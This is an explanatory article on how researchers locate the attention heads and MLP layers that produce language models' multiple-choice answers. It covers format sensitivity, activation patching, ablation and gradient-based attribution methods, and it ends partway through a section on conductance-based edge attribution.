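# Finding the model components behind multiple-choice answers, and how they change with question format

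## What does a model have to do to answer a multiple-choice question?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each possible next piece. Multiple-choice questions are among the most common tests of these models, mainly because a program can mark the answers. They are also used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a network computes its outputs. Researchers intervene on the network's internal parts while it processes a question to find the parts that made it output B rather than A, C or D. One-letter answers suit this work because the model chooses in a single prediction and researchers have only four probabilities to compare.

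### From the prompt to four scores

Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, gave two small models questions like this one (slightly shortened), which comes from ARC-Easy, a collection of grade-school science questions:

```
Question: What would be most useful at home in a power failure?
A. flashlights and batteries
B. hats and sunscreen
C. raincoats and umbrellas
D. insect spray and jackets
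Answer:
```

The letters are the labels, and the wording after each letter is the option text. The prompt's format is everything except the question's content and the option text, including the labels, the order of the options, the punctuation, any instructions or worked examples, and the form of answer requested. A template is one fixed wording and layout into which a tester inserts different questions.

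A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are mostly words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the network carries one vector for each token position from its first layer to its last. This vector is called the residual stream, and every part of the network reads from it and adds to it.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that alternate between attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, uses the weights to mix the values, and adds the mixture to the residual stream at the current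 position. If a query matches the key at the letter A much better than any other key, the head copies information almost entirely from there. MLP layers work on one position at a time, transforming the vector at that position and adding the result back. A component is any part that researchers can intervene on separately, usually one attention head or one MLP layer.

Heads cannot draw on positions to their right, so only the last position, just after "Answer:", has access to the whole prompt. The model makes its prediction there. A final matrix, the unembedding, converts the residual stream at the last position into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, wrote this step out for Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 64 heads in each layer.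 In slightly simplified form:

$$\text{logits} = W_U \,\frac{1}{\text{RMS}} \sum_{\ell=1}^{80}\Big( m_\ell + \sum_{i=1}^{64} h_\ell^{\,i} \Big)$$

Here $m_\ell$ is the output of the MLP in layer $\ell$, $h_\ell^{\,i}$ is the output of head $i$ in that layer, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. RMS is the root-mean-square size of the final vector, and the model divides the vector by it before computing the scores. For a fixed RMS, the score for "A" is the sum of 5,200 contributions, one from each component, so we can calculate how much each component adds directly. This direct contribution may not be a component's full effect on the answer, because the component can also change the inputs to later components.

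The tester then takes the label with the largest of the four logits as the model's answer. This ignores all other tokens, even though they can hold a good share of the probability. In Qwen3-0.6B, the smaller of the two models that Khan and his co-authors tested, the four letters together received 79% of the probability. Interpretability researchers often compare just two labels, using the logit difference, which is one label's logit minus the other's. The preference between the two labels reverses when this difference crosses zero.

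### Finding the option and finding its letter

To get the power-failure question right, a model has to favour flashlights over sunscreen, and it has to output "A". These are separate tasks, because flashlights are connected to A only in this prompt. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) follows earlier work by Robinson and Wingate in calling the second task symbol binding, which means linking the chosen option's text to its label so that the model outputs the right label.

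Two common ways of scoring a model on the same question require different abilities. Label scoring compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D, so it requires symbol binding. Text scoring compares the probabilities of the option texts, so a model can do well without handling letters. In 2023 Lieberum and colleagues applied both methods to three sizes of Chinchilla on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of roughly 16,000 questions on subjects from high-school biology to professional accounting. Each prompt included five worked examples.

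| Chinchilla model | Accuracy by label | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion parameters | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion parameters | 68% | 65% |

Guessing gives 25%. By the text measure, the 7-billion-parameter model therefore had some relevant knowledge, but almost none of it showed in the letters it chose. Seven points above chance is weak evidence for that conclusion. The researchers also ran a synthetic test that required no knowledge: the prompt named a random token, and the model had to give the letter of the option containing it. Only the 70-billion-parameter model beat chance on this test.

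The smaller models may have failed because multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data, rather than because symbol binding needs a larger model. Lieberum and colleagues suspected this themselves, and later models fit this explanation. Qwen3-1.7B, about a quarter of the size of the Chinchilla model that scored 26%, averages 67% by label in Khan and colleagues' tests on four benchmarks, including MMLU.

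Wiegreffe and colleagues built a cleaner test of symbol binding, which they call Colors. A typical item reads "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" and offers yellow, grey, blue and pink under the labels A to D. The prompt already contains the answer, so the model only has to find its letter. Three worked examples come before each of the 105 test questions. The correct colour takes each of the four positions in turn, so a model that always outputs the same letter scores 25%. When the researchers removed the options and let the models name the colour, every model got every item right. Some of those models still failed when they had to answer with a letter, which shows that their difficulty was with the multiple-choice format.

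Colors also shows when a model acquires the skill. The Allen Institute for AI publishes versions of its Olmo models saved during training. Between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 0724 base model went from near-chance accuracy on Colors to nearly 100%, while it was still poor at harder benchmarks. The logit differences between the right letter and the other three grew more gradually than accuracy. At 100,000 and 200,000 steps, the right letter already ranked first, but the differences were small, and they widened substantially only with much more training.

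### How far answers move with the order of the options

An answer chosen by a small margin is easy to overturn, and two papers that first circulated in 2023 showed that reordering the options can do it. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reported performance gaps of about 13 to 75% between orderings, depending on the model and the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues traced much of the effect to a preference for particular letters. The models in both studies are now old, but newer models still show the effect.

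On the power-failure question, Qwen3-0.6B chooses the flashlights wherever they appear in the list. Khan and colleagues then stored the model's weights in 4 bits each instead of 16, which saves memory but reduces accuracy, and rotated the options through four orders. The compressed model answered "A" all four times, whatever option A was. They picked this item by a rule that favours examples of this kind. Averaged over the four orders, the compressed model still gave the flashlights the highest probability, 0.38 against 0.24 for the runner-up. It had kept some information about the right option, but its bias towards A hid this in three of the four orders. Without compression, such changes are less extreme but still common in models this small. Over eight orders, Qwen3-0.6B gave more than one answer to 77% of questions, and Qwen3-1.7B to 55%.

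Larger models change their answers on fewer questions when the options are rotated. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, gave four models every question under each rotation of its options and counted the questions where the text of the chosen option changed at least once. ARC-Challenge is the harder companion to ARC-Easy.

| Model | MMLU accuracy | Answers that change, MMLU | Answers that change, ARC-Challenge |
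|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 20% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 23% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% | 31% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 55% | 30% |

In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Ok, Park and Lee (2026) found the same relation between accuracy and stability on a much larger scale, running 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks. The share of questions with a changing answer falls as accuracy rises (a rank correlation of −0.95). Part of this is arithmetic, since a model that is nearly always right has little room to change its answers, but the relation also holds where this limit doesn't apply. Position still matters a good deal. On benchmarks with more than two options, when every correct answer was moved to the same letter, accuracy differed by 16.7 points on average between the best letter and the worst.

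Ok and colleagues also found that answers mostly change on questions where the model's two leading options were already close in probability. They also proved that a common measure of letter bias combines two quantities. If every option appears equally often in every position, the unevenness with which a model picks the letters equals the share of questions whose answer changes, multiplied by how strongly those changing answers favour particular letters. Two models can therefore have the same bias score even though one changes its answers much more often, if its changing answers favour particular letters less strongly.

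Recent commercial models often change their answers even when the prompt stays the same, so a changed answer after the options are reordered is weak evidence that order matters. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 1,700 difficult questions. They asked each question eight times with the options in the same order and eight times with the order varied. Reordering raised the share of questions with a changed choice by only 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points over repetition, and accuracy stayed within a 2.6-point range. Models still differed widely on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions with four options each. Of the questions it first answered correctly, GPT-6.1-sol got 3.3% wrong at least once over the eight orders, while GLM-5.3-Flash got 44.9% wrong. On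 the main set of questions, though, GLM-5.3-Flash got nearly as many wrong in this way under repetition alone.

Two features of this experiment limit what it implies for work on components. Each label moved with its option text, so the test changed the position of the options but not their labels. The six models could also reason briefly before answering, whereas interpretability studies mostly examine a single pass through the network. Song and colleagues tested twelve openly available models without written reasoning, taking each answer directly from the option probabilities. These models were far more sensitive to order than the six. They almost always repeated their answers when the order was fixed, but lost 23 to 64% of their initially correct answers when the options were reordered. Their training also differs, so the lack of reasoning may not be the cause.

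### Labels, punctuation and the form of the answer

Order is only one part of the format. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) controlled for order by rotating the options, and varied the labels (A/B/C/D, a/b/c/d, 1/2/3/4 or Roman numerals), the punctuation next to each label, and the separator between options. They tested the resulting 48 formats on seven models that answer questions about images. In the worst case they found, LLaVA-OV's accuracy differed by nearly 50 points between two formats, enough to move it from second-to-last place to first. GPT-5.2-mini, on a different dataset, stayed between 67.6 and 71.8% across all 48.

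Some of this instability comes from tokenization. Some tokenizers merge a label with its bracket, so "(A" becomes one token and the prompt never contains the bare "A" token that the model has to output. Models with such tokenizers often lost accuracy in the affected formats. Gemma-3, whose tokenizer kept every label as a separate token, varied least of the seven models. Tokenization also affects scoring, because a tester can score either the token "A" or the token " A", which begins with a space. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that scoring the token with the space gave higher MMLU accuracy for every model tested, and that the gain was significant for all but two.

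Even punctuation outside the question can affect accuracy. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the worked examples. Across 30 characters, MMLU accuracy varied by 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 24 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o scored 79% with "@" and 33% with "?", but it averaged 69% over all the characters, with a standard deviation of 9 points, so a few characters caused most of the loss in accuracy.

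Label scoring and text scoring also give very different results, and either can produce the higher score. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared the two methods in 22 models without worked examples. For text scoring, they left the options out of the prompt and measured how probable each option's text was as a continuation, adjusted for its length. On MMLU, the models averaged 63.6% with label scoring and 40.1% with text scoring. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, they averaged 34.4% with label scoring and 70.8% with text scoring. Adding up to ten worked examples narrowed these gaps but did not reliably close them.

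These results complicate the division between knowledge and symbol binding. Text scoring can understate knowledge, because a "which of the following" question makes little sense when the model isn't shown the options. Poor symbol binding also cannot fully explain the low HellaSwag scores, since the same models reached 64% on MMLU when answering with letters. Lee and colleagues suggest that models do best under text scoring when the task resembles continuing ordinary prose, which is what they were trained to do. A test like Colors, which removes the need for knowledge, is better evidence that symbol binding is a separate skill.

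None of these experiments involved examining the network's internals. Liu and Chu (2026) did some of this in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, where they gave models of up to 4 billion parameters 500 questions from each of several datasets in 12 templates. The template usually had more influence on the logits than the question did. In Llama-3.2-3B, the internal vectors for two templates with the same meaning started out close together and moved further apart from layer to layer. This could be because the same heads and MLP layers do the same work in both templates, but their outputs differ just enough to change a close decision. That would fit the finding that answers change mostly on near-ties. Or one template might use components that hardly matter in the other. We can't tell from accuracy figures whether a change of format changes which components produce the answer.

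## How is the effect of one component on the answer measured?

To test whether a component contributes to an answer, researchers change the component's output while the model runs and measure how much the answer changes. The reasoning comes from causal mediation analysis, a method for separating the routes by which a cause produces an effect.

### From drug trials to language models

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, discussed a drug that gives some patients a headache. These patients take aspirin, which may itself act on the disease. The aspirin is a mediator, because the drug changes how much of it a patient takes and that amount may change whether the patient recovers. Let $x$ be 1 if the patient gets the drug and 0 if not, let $Z(x)$ be the amount of aspirin the patient then takes, and let $Y(x, z)$ be the outcome with treatment $x$ and aspirin $z$. For one patient, Pearl's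 definitions come to:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= Y(1, Z(1)) - Y(0, Z(0)) \\
\text{direct effect} &= Y(1, Z(0)) - Y(0, Z(0)) \\
\text{indirect effect} &= Y(0, Z(1)) - Y(0, Z(0))
\end{aligned}$$

We find the direct effect by imagining that the patient gets the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would without it. We find the indirect effect by imagining that the patient doesn't get the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would with it.

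In linear systems the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, but in other systems they may not. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when given the drug, and neither medicine works without the other. The drug cures this patient, so the total effect is large. But the direct effect is that of the drug without aspirin, and the indirect effect is that of aspirin without the drug, so both are zero. Neural networks aren't linear either, so the same can happen with their components.

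Researchers can run a language model on the same prompt as often as they like and set any internal value by hand, so they can estimate these quantities without the extra assumptions needed in medicine, where a doctor can't both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues did this in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) to study gender bias, mainly in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. In one example, the prompt "The nurse said that" gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To see how much of this passed through a particular neuron or attention head, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set only that component to the value it has when the prompt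 contains "man". They called the resulting change in the ratio the component's indirect effect.

The terms "total", "direct" and "indirect effect" have since acquired a second meaning. Vig and colleagues treated the change of prompt as the cause and the component as the mediator. Lieberum and colleagues, in their 2023 study of Chinchilla, treated the component as the cause. In this newer usage, a component's total effect is the whole change in the answer when the component's output changes. The direct effect is the part that goes straight from that output to the logits, and the indirect effect is the part that goes through later components. What Vig and colleagues called a head's indirect effect is therefore its total effect in the newer usage.

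### Activation patching

Researchers now usually call this kind of intervention activation patching. It needs a base prompt, which is the prompt under study, and a source prompt, which supplies the replacement values. Papers often call the two "corrupted" and "clean", but they don't agree on which is which. The procedure is:

1. Run the source prompt and store the output of every component.
2. Run the base prompt and record the logit difference between the two answers of interest.
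3. Run the base prompt again, but replace one component's output with the stored one. Let all later components compute as usual from the altered residual stream.
4. Record the new logit difference, then repeat step 3 for the next component.

To compare components, researchers scale the change by the distance between the two unpatched runs. If $d$ is the logit difference, then:

$$\text{score} = \frac{d_{\text{base}} - d_{\text{patched}}}{d_{\text{base}} - d_{\text{source}}}$$

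Suppose the right answer is A on the base prompt and C on the source prompt, and $d$ is the logit of A minus the logit of C. It is +4 on the base prompt, −4 on the source prompt, and −2 on the base prompt after patching one head. The score is (4 + 2)/(4 + 4) = 6/8 = 0.75, so patching this head moved $d$ three quarters of the way from its base value to its source value. C now has a higher logit than A, which happens in this example once the score passes 0.5. A score of 0 means the patch left $d$ unchanged, and a negative score means it moved $d$ further in favor of A.

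Scores can exceed 1. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) used the same formula with the logit of the source prompt's answer instead of a logit difference, and some of its patches at the last token raised that logit above its value on the source prompt. The scores of different components also don't have to add up to 1. If an early head supplies information that a later head uses, patching either one can move the answer, so both scores include the effect of that information.

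Wiegreffe and colleagues used pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly and whose right answers differ. They first patched the whole residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time, and then the outputs of attention layers, MLP layers, and individual attention heads. Each patch needs its own run of the model, so for large models researchers often estimate each patch's effect from gradients instead.

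Researchers also have to choose which token positions to copy between. The last token of the base prompt always corresponds to the last token of the source prompt, but earlier positions may not match. If an option has moved from first place to third, its stored activation could go to the position of the same text or the position of the same label. Wong and colleagues tried both at the line breaks after the options. When they moved the correct option and copied the whole residual stream in Llama-3.2-3B, the score was 0.70 if they matched the options by text and 0.18 if they matched them by label.

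### How the source prompt decides what patching finds

Patching detects only information that differs between the two prompts. The base prompt and the three source prompts below all use the earlier power-failure question with the same options, of which flashlights is the right one.

| Place | Base | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A. flashlights | A. raincoats | C. flashlights | C. raincoats |
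| Second | B. hats | B. hats | B. hats | B. hats |
| Third | C. raincoats | C. flashlights | A. raincoats | A. flashlights |
| Fourth | D. insect spray | D. insect spray | D. insect spray | D. insect spray |
| Right answer | A | C | C | A |

Source 1 moves the flashlights to third place, where the label is C. Source 2 leaves them in first place but changes their label to C. Source 3 moves them to third place and changes the label there to A.

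A head's output might represent only the position of the correct option, which later components use to look up the label. With source 1, its stored output represents third position. When we copy this output into the base run, the later components find the label C in third position, and the answer becomes C. Copying the output of a head that represents the letter itself would also change the answer to C, so we couldn't tell the two heads apart using source 1.

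The other source prompts separate the effects of the two heads. Under source 2, the right option is still in first place, so the position head's output stays the same and patching it doesn't change the answer. Patching the letter head changes the answer to C. Under source 3, the right letter is still A, so patching the letter head doesn't change the answer. Patching the position head changes it to C, because the head's stored output represents third place and the third label in the base prompt is C.

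| What the head's output represents | Answer after patching from source 1 | From source 2 | From source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the right option | C | A | C |
| Letter of the right option | C | C | A |
| Wording of the right option | A | A | A |

The last row shows that none of the three sources can reveal a head that represents only the wording of the right answer. Flashlights are the right answer in every prompt, so such a head has the same output each time, and patching it does nothing. Finding it requires a source prompt in which a different option text is right.

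Source 3 doesn't meet Wiegreffe and colleagues' second condition, because its right answer is the same as the base prompt's. The normalised score doesn't work here either, because the logit difference is about +4 on both prompts, which makes the denominator close to zero. We can still use the raw change in the logit difference, or divide that change by the distance between the base prompt and source 1.

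Wiegreffe and colleagues used sources of the first type, which change position and letter together. Lieberum and colleagues used other questions with a different right answer, and kept the labels in the order A to D in their main patching experiments, so position and letter also changed together. Wong and colleagues used sources of both the first and the second type, and remark that the source prompt "essentially defines the task". Two studies that use different sources can therefore find different components in the same model without contradicting each other. Real heads may also represent a mixture of position and letter, and patching them would then have some effect with any of these sources.

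### Reading a component's contribution without patching

For direct effects there is a cheaper method, direct logit attribution. Because the components' contributions to the logits add up when the final scaling is fixed, it needs only a single run. If $f$ is a component's output at the last token and $w_t$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for label $t$, the contribution to that label is:

$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{\text{RMS}}\, w_t \cdot f$$

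Lieberum and colleagues then subtracted the mean over the four labels:

$$\Delta_t^{\text{net}} = \Delta_t - \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\Delta_A + \Delta_B + \Delta_C + \Delta_D\right)$$

If a head adds 3 to A, 1 to B, 1 to C and −1 to D, the mean is 1 and the net contributions are +2, 0, 0 and −2. Subtracting the mean makes sense because raising all four labels equally doesn't help the model choose between them. But it hides some components that matter. A head that adds 3 to every label has a net contribution of zero, although it may be why the model answers with a letter at all. Subtracting the mean over the whole vocabulary instead would detect this head, along with any component that raises the right letter's probability only by lowering unrelated tokens.

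Assuming fixed scaling is usually safe when patching one component. In Chinchilla, the last few layers contribute most of the final vector's size, so patching a single component barely changes that size. Removing components in those last layers, however, could change it a lot.

A more serious limit is that direct logit attribution misses the effects a component has through later components. Lieberum and colleagues compared direct and total effects in Chinchilla and found that the two matched only loosely. One head in layer 24 had a large total effect, mostly through the information it supplied to later heads. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation for this.

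Vocabulary projection, often called the "logit lens", applies the same idea to the residual stream as a whole. Researchers take the vector at the last token after a middle layer, apply the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, and get the scores the model would output if it stopped there. Repeating this for each layer shows at which layer the right letter moves ahead of the others.

Projection doesn't intervene on the model, so it can't show that a layer caused the answer. It can also miss information that the model hasn't yet converted into scores for letters. In Olmo 0724 7B Instruct, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that patching the residual stream at the last token changed the predicted letter only from layer 24 onwards, but the largest rises in the letter's projected score came at layers 26 and 29. The model probably has the information about the answer by layer 24 and converts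 it into a higher score for the letter over the next few layers.

### Logits or probabilities

The size of an effect depends on whether it is measured in logits or probabilities. Suppose that A and C share all the probability between them. A patch that lowers the A-minus-C logit difference from 4 to 2 reduces the probability of A from 98% to 88%. A patch that lowers it from 1 to −1 reduces the probability from 73% to 27%. Both patches lower the logit difference by 2, but the second looks more than four times as strong on the probability scale, only because the model was less certain to begin with. Measuring effects in probability therefore gives more weight to questions where A and C were already close.

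Logits are also better for detecting components that make an option less likely. If D's probability is already near zero, a head that lowers it further hardly changes it, but the change in the logit is easy to see. Wiegreffe and colleagues report both measures because probabilities show whether a letter is more likely than the other tokens in the vocabulary, allow comparisons between models whose logits have different scales, and don't change when a patch raises every token's logit by the same amount.

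Unlike the logit of a single label, a logit difference also cancels any change that affects both labels equally. But it ignores the other options, so the difference between A and C may hardly change even if a patch makes the model answer B.

### Restoring, disrupting and ablating

In many experiments, the model produces the behaviour under study on only one of the two prompts. The other prompt might have noise added to its words, for example. Researchers can disrupt the successful run by copying in an activation from the failed one ("noising"), or restore the failed run by copying in an activation from the successful one ("denoising"). *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes disrupting as a test of whether a component is necessary and restoring as a test of whether it is sufficient.

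The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads is enough to produce the right letter, disrupting one does nothing because the other still works, but restoring one in a bad run brings back the answer. If the model needs both heads, disrupting either one destroys the answer, while restoring only one doesn't help. Patching between two intact multiple-choice prompts combines the two tests, since the copied activation removes information that favoured A and adds information that favours C.

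Restoring components can also miss the early part of a computation. If restoring a few late components brings back the answer, the earlier components that normally feed them are not needed in that run. Lieberum and colleagues point out that this method finds only a cross-section of the circuit (the set of components that together produce the behaviour).

Researchers use ablation to remove a component's contribution without putting another answer in its place. They can set the component's output to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to its value on another prompt from the same dataset (resampling). Suppose a head adds 5 to the A-minus-C difference on the base prompt, 3 on average, and 1 on a prompt where C is right. Counting only direct effects, zero ablation lowers the difference by 5, mean ablation by 2, and resampling from that last prompt by 4.

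These figures differ because the head favours A whatever the question is. Zero ablation removes this constant preference along with the rest of the head's output, while mean ablation leaves it in place. Mean ablation is therefore better for finding components that respond to the right option, but it would hide a head that causes a fixed bias towards A. Zero ablation may also give later components an input they never receive in normal use, so the model may fail for reasons unrelated to the question. Resampling uses a value that the component really produces, but the result depends on which prompt the value came from. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, the choice of ablation method can change which circuit researchers find for the same model and task.

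### When later components compensate

In a patched run, later components respond to the altered residual stream. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference, and when we remove its contribution, a later head that normally adds nothing starts to add 2. The logit difference falls by only 1, and we might conclude that the first head hardly matters. Wang and colleagues described such backup behaviour in GPT-2 in 2022. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that it distorted some of their results. They also suggested, without testing it, that late parts of Chinchilla might weaken logits that have become too strong, which would reduce the total effect of any component that raises them.

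A small total effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant. Comparing it with the direct effect helps, because the direct effect leaves out the response of later components. In this example the direct effect is 3 and the total effect is 1, so later components made up for 2. The backup is harder to interpret, because the later head can produce the original answer when the first head fails but did nothing in the original run. It would be a mistake to list it among the components that produced the answer in that run.

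### Testing components together

If components can replace one another, or work only in combination, testing them one at a time isn't enough. In the smallest standard version of GPT-2, Vig and colleagues found that the separate effects of all neurons in their experiment added up to 4.0, but changing all of them at once had an effect of 112.3. They concluded that the neurons amplify one another.

Part of this gap probably comes from their measure. The ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of the logit difference, so contributions that add in logits multiply in the ratio. If many neurons each have a small effect and these effects sum to 4.0, adding their contributions in logits gives a joint effect of about $e^{4} - 1 \approx 54$, even if the neurons don't interact. This calculation is rough, because the published figures are averages over prompts with very different effects. Vig and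 colleagues also report that their findings held under several other measures. Still, a joint effect 28 times the sum of the single effects doesn't mean that the interactions are that strong.

The effects of individual attention heads added up to within about 11% of their joint effect in every version of GPT-2 tested. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs of heads in one of the same models, also on a test of gender bias, and found some pairs whose joint effect clearly differed from the sum of their separate effects. Both findings can be right, because interactions that strengthen the joint effect and interactions that weaken it can cancel out across all the heads.

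Testing every possible set of heads is impossible, since even GPT-2 small, with 144 heads, has more than 700 trillion possible sets of ten. The simplest shortcut is to rank the heads by their individual effects and take the top ones, but this can select several heads that have the same function and miss heads that matter only in combination. A greedy search instead adds one head at a time, each time choosing the one that most increases the joint effect. Vig and colleagues used this method to find ten heads that together matched the effect of changing all 144. The search becomes very slow in larger models because it has to retest every remaining head at each step.

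Yan and colleagues replaced these searches with a continuous optimisation. They gave each component $i$ a setting $m_i$ between 0 and 1, which mixes its normal output $h_i$ with its output on the other prompt, $h_i'$:

$$\bar{h}_i = (1 - m_i)\, h_i + m_i\, h_i'$$

Each component has a setting between 0 and 1. At 0 the component works normally, and at 1 the patch replaces its output completely. Gradient descent adjusts all the settings together to maximize their combined effect. A penalty that grows during the search pushes most settings to 0 and discourages values between 0 and 1. The search stops when few enough components have a setting above 0.5.

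On a gender-bias test with GPT-2 medium, the 10% of heads with the largest single effects had a joint effect of 0.191, compared with 0.208 for the set found by greedy search and 0.203 for the new method's set. The greedy search took almost six hours, and the new method took under two minutes. But the new method doesn't always find the best set. On the same test with Llama-3.2-1B, the top 10% of heads by single effect had a joint effect of 0.450, compared with 0.366 for the new method's set. Yan and colleagues didn't test multiple-choice questions, but Lieberum and colleagues patched 45 heads and MLP layers in Chinchilla together on such questions and recovered most of the model's performance on the MMLU topics they studied.

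Different search methods also select different heads, even when the joint effects are almost equal. Yan and colleagues used each method to select 20% of the heads in GPT-2 small, then compared the sets by Jaccard overlap, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. The set from their own method had an overlap of 0.64 with the greedy set and 0.44 with the set of heads that had the largest single effects. The joint effects of the three sets were 0.115, 0.116 and 0.111, respectively. Changing the search method can therefore change the list of components even when the model, prompts and measure stay the same.

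## How can thousands of components be scored at once?

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, so testing all the heads and MLP layers in Chinchilla takes 5,200 runs for one pair of prompts and 520,000 for a hundred pairs. Testing the connections between components takes far more runs, because the residual stream connects every component to every later one. Chinchilla has about 40 million connections if we count each head's query, key and value inputs separately.

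Early automated searches patched connections one at a time. ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery) starts at the output, works backwards, and drops each connection whose patch hardly changes the result. According to *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), this takes a forward pass for every connection. Many researchers now estimate the effects from gradients instead, which takes a few passes no matter how many components the model has.

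### Estimating a patch from a gradient

Let $a$ be a component's output and $d$ the logit difference. The gradient of $d$ with respect to $a$ tells us how fast $d$ changes when we change each number in $a$ slightly. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, multiplies these rates by the changes that a patch would make:

$$d_{\text{base}} - d_{\text{patched}} \approx (a_{\text{base}} - a_{\text{source}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial d}{\partial a}\right|_{\text{base}}$$

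This first-order estimate treats $d$ as linear in $a$. Suppose a head's output has only two numbers, its base value minus its source value is (0.5, −1), and the gradient is (4, −2). The estimate is 0.5 × 4 + (−1) × (−2) = 4. If $d$ is +4 on the base prompt and −4 on the source prompt, patching this head should bring $d$ down to about 0, for a score of 4/8 = 0.5.

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, gives the gradients for all components in one backward pass. Researchers therefore need two forward passes, one on each prompt, and one backward pass, which makes the method practical for large models. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, used attribution patching on 13 models of up to 32 billion parameters. They scored every unit inside the MLP layers, kept the top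 1%, and then actually patched those units to check that their conclusions didn't depend on the approximation.

They also measured the model's preference between its own answers to the two prompts, rather than between the correct answers. This choice also matters for multiple-choice questions. If the right answer is A and the model picks B, the gradient of A's logit minus C's shows which components would help A against C, but not which ones produced B.

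### Where a single gradient fails

The straight-line assumption gives poor estimates when a component's effect has levelled off. Suppose a component affects the output through $\tanh(a)$, an S-shaped function that flattens out near 1, and a patch lowers $a$ from 3 to 0. The output falls by 0.995. But the slope at $a = 3$ is only 0.0099, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 0.030 and would rank this component near the bottom of the list. Using the slope at $a = 0$, which is 1, would predict a fall of 3, about three times the actual fall.

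We can get a much more accurate estimate by averaging slopes along the way. If we divide the distance into five equal steps and take the slope at the middle of each, the average is 0.332. Multiplying this by the distance of 3 gives 0.995, which is correct to three decimals.

Attention saturates in the same way. When a head puts 99.9% of its attention on one label, a small change to its query barely changes its attention weights, although a query from another prompt might make it attend to a different label.

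The choice of measure can also make the gradient useless. Some researchers measure a patch's effect by the KL divergence between the model's original output probabilities and its new ones. This divergence is zero before any patch and can never be negative, so it is at its minimum in the unpatched model, where every gradient is therefore zero. Syed, Rager and Conmy point this out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) and used measures such as the logit difference to avoid the problem.

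### Scoring connections

The same paper introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores the connections between components ("edges") and keeps those with the highest scores. For a connection from a sender $u$ to a receiver $v$, the score is:

$$\text{EAP}(u \to v) = \left(a_u^{\text{base}} - a_u^{\text{source}}\right) \cdot \frac{\partial d}{\partial\, \text{input}_v}$$

The input of $v$ is the sum of everything earlier components added to the residual stream. A small change in this sum has the same effect on $v$ whichever component it came from, so one gradient per receiver is enough for all its senders. EAP therefore needs no more passes than attribution patching does for single components. Unlike single-component attribution patching, it can also show whether a head matters because it feeds a particular later head or because it adds directly to the logits.

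EAP still relies on a single gradient, so it has the same trouble with flat regions. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Michael Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced in 2024, averages gradients as we did for tanh. The usual version blends the token embeddings, which are the vectors that enter the first layer. Starting from the source prompt's embeddings, it moves to the base prompt's in $K$ equal steps. Let $a^k$ be the component's output after $k$ steps and $g^k$ the gradient at that point. The score is:

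$$\text{EAP-IG} = \left(a^K - a^0\right) \cdot \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k$$

This takes one forward and one backward pass per step. The number of steps matters because the formula uses the gradient at the start of each step rather than the middle. In the tanh example, starting from 0, five steps would give 1.29 and 200 would give 1.002.

### Weighting the gradients correctly

EAP-IG gives every step the same weight, although the steps are equal only in the embeddings. A component deep in the network may hardly change over most of the path and then change abruptly. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, proposed conductance-based EAP (CEAP), which weights each gradient by how far the component's output moves in that step:

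$$\text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k \cdot \left(a^{k+1} - a^k\right)$$

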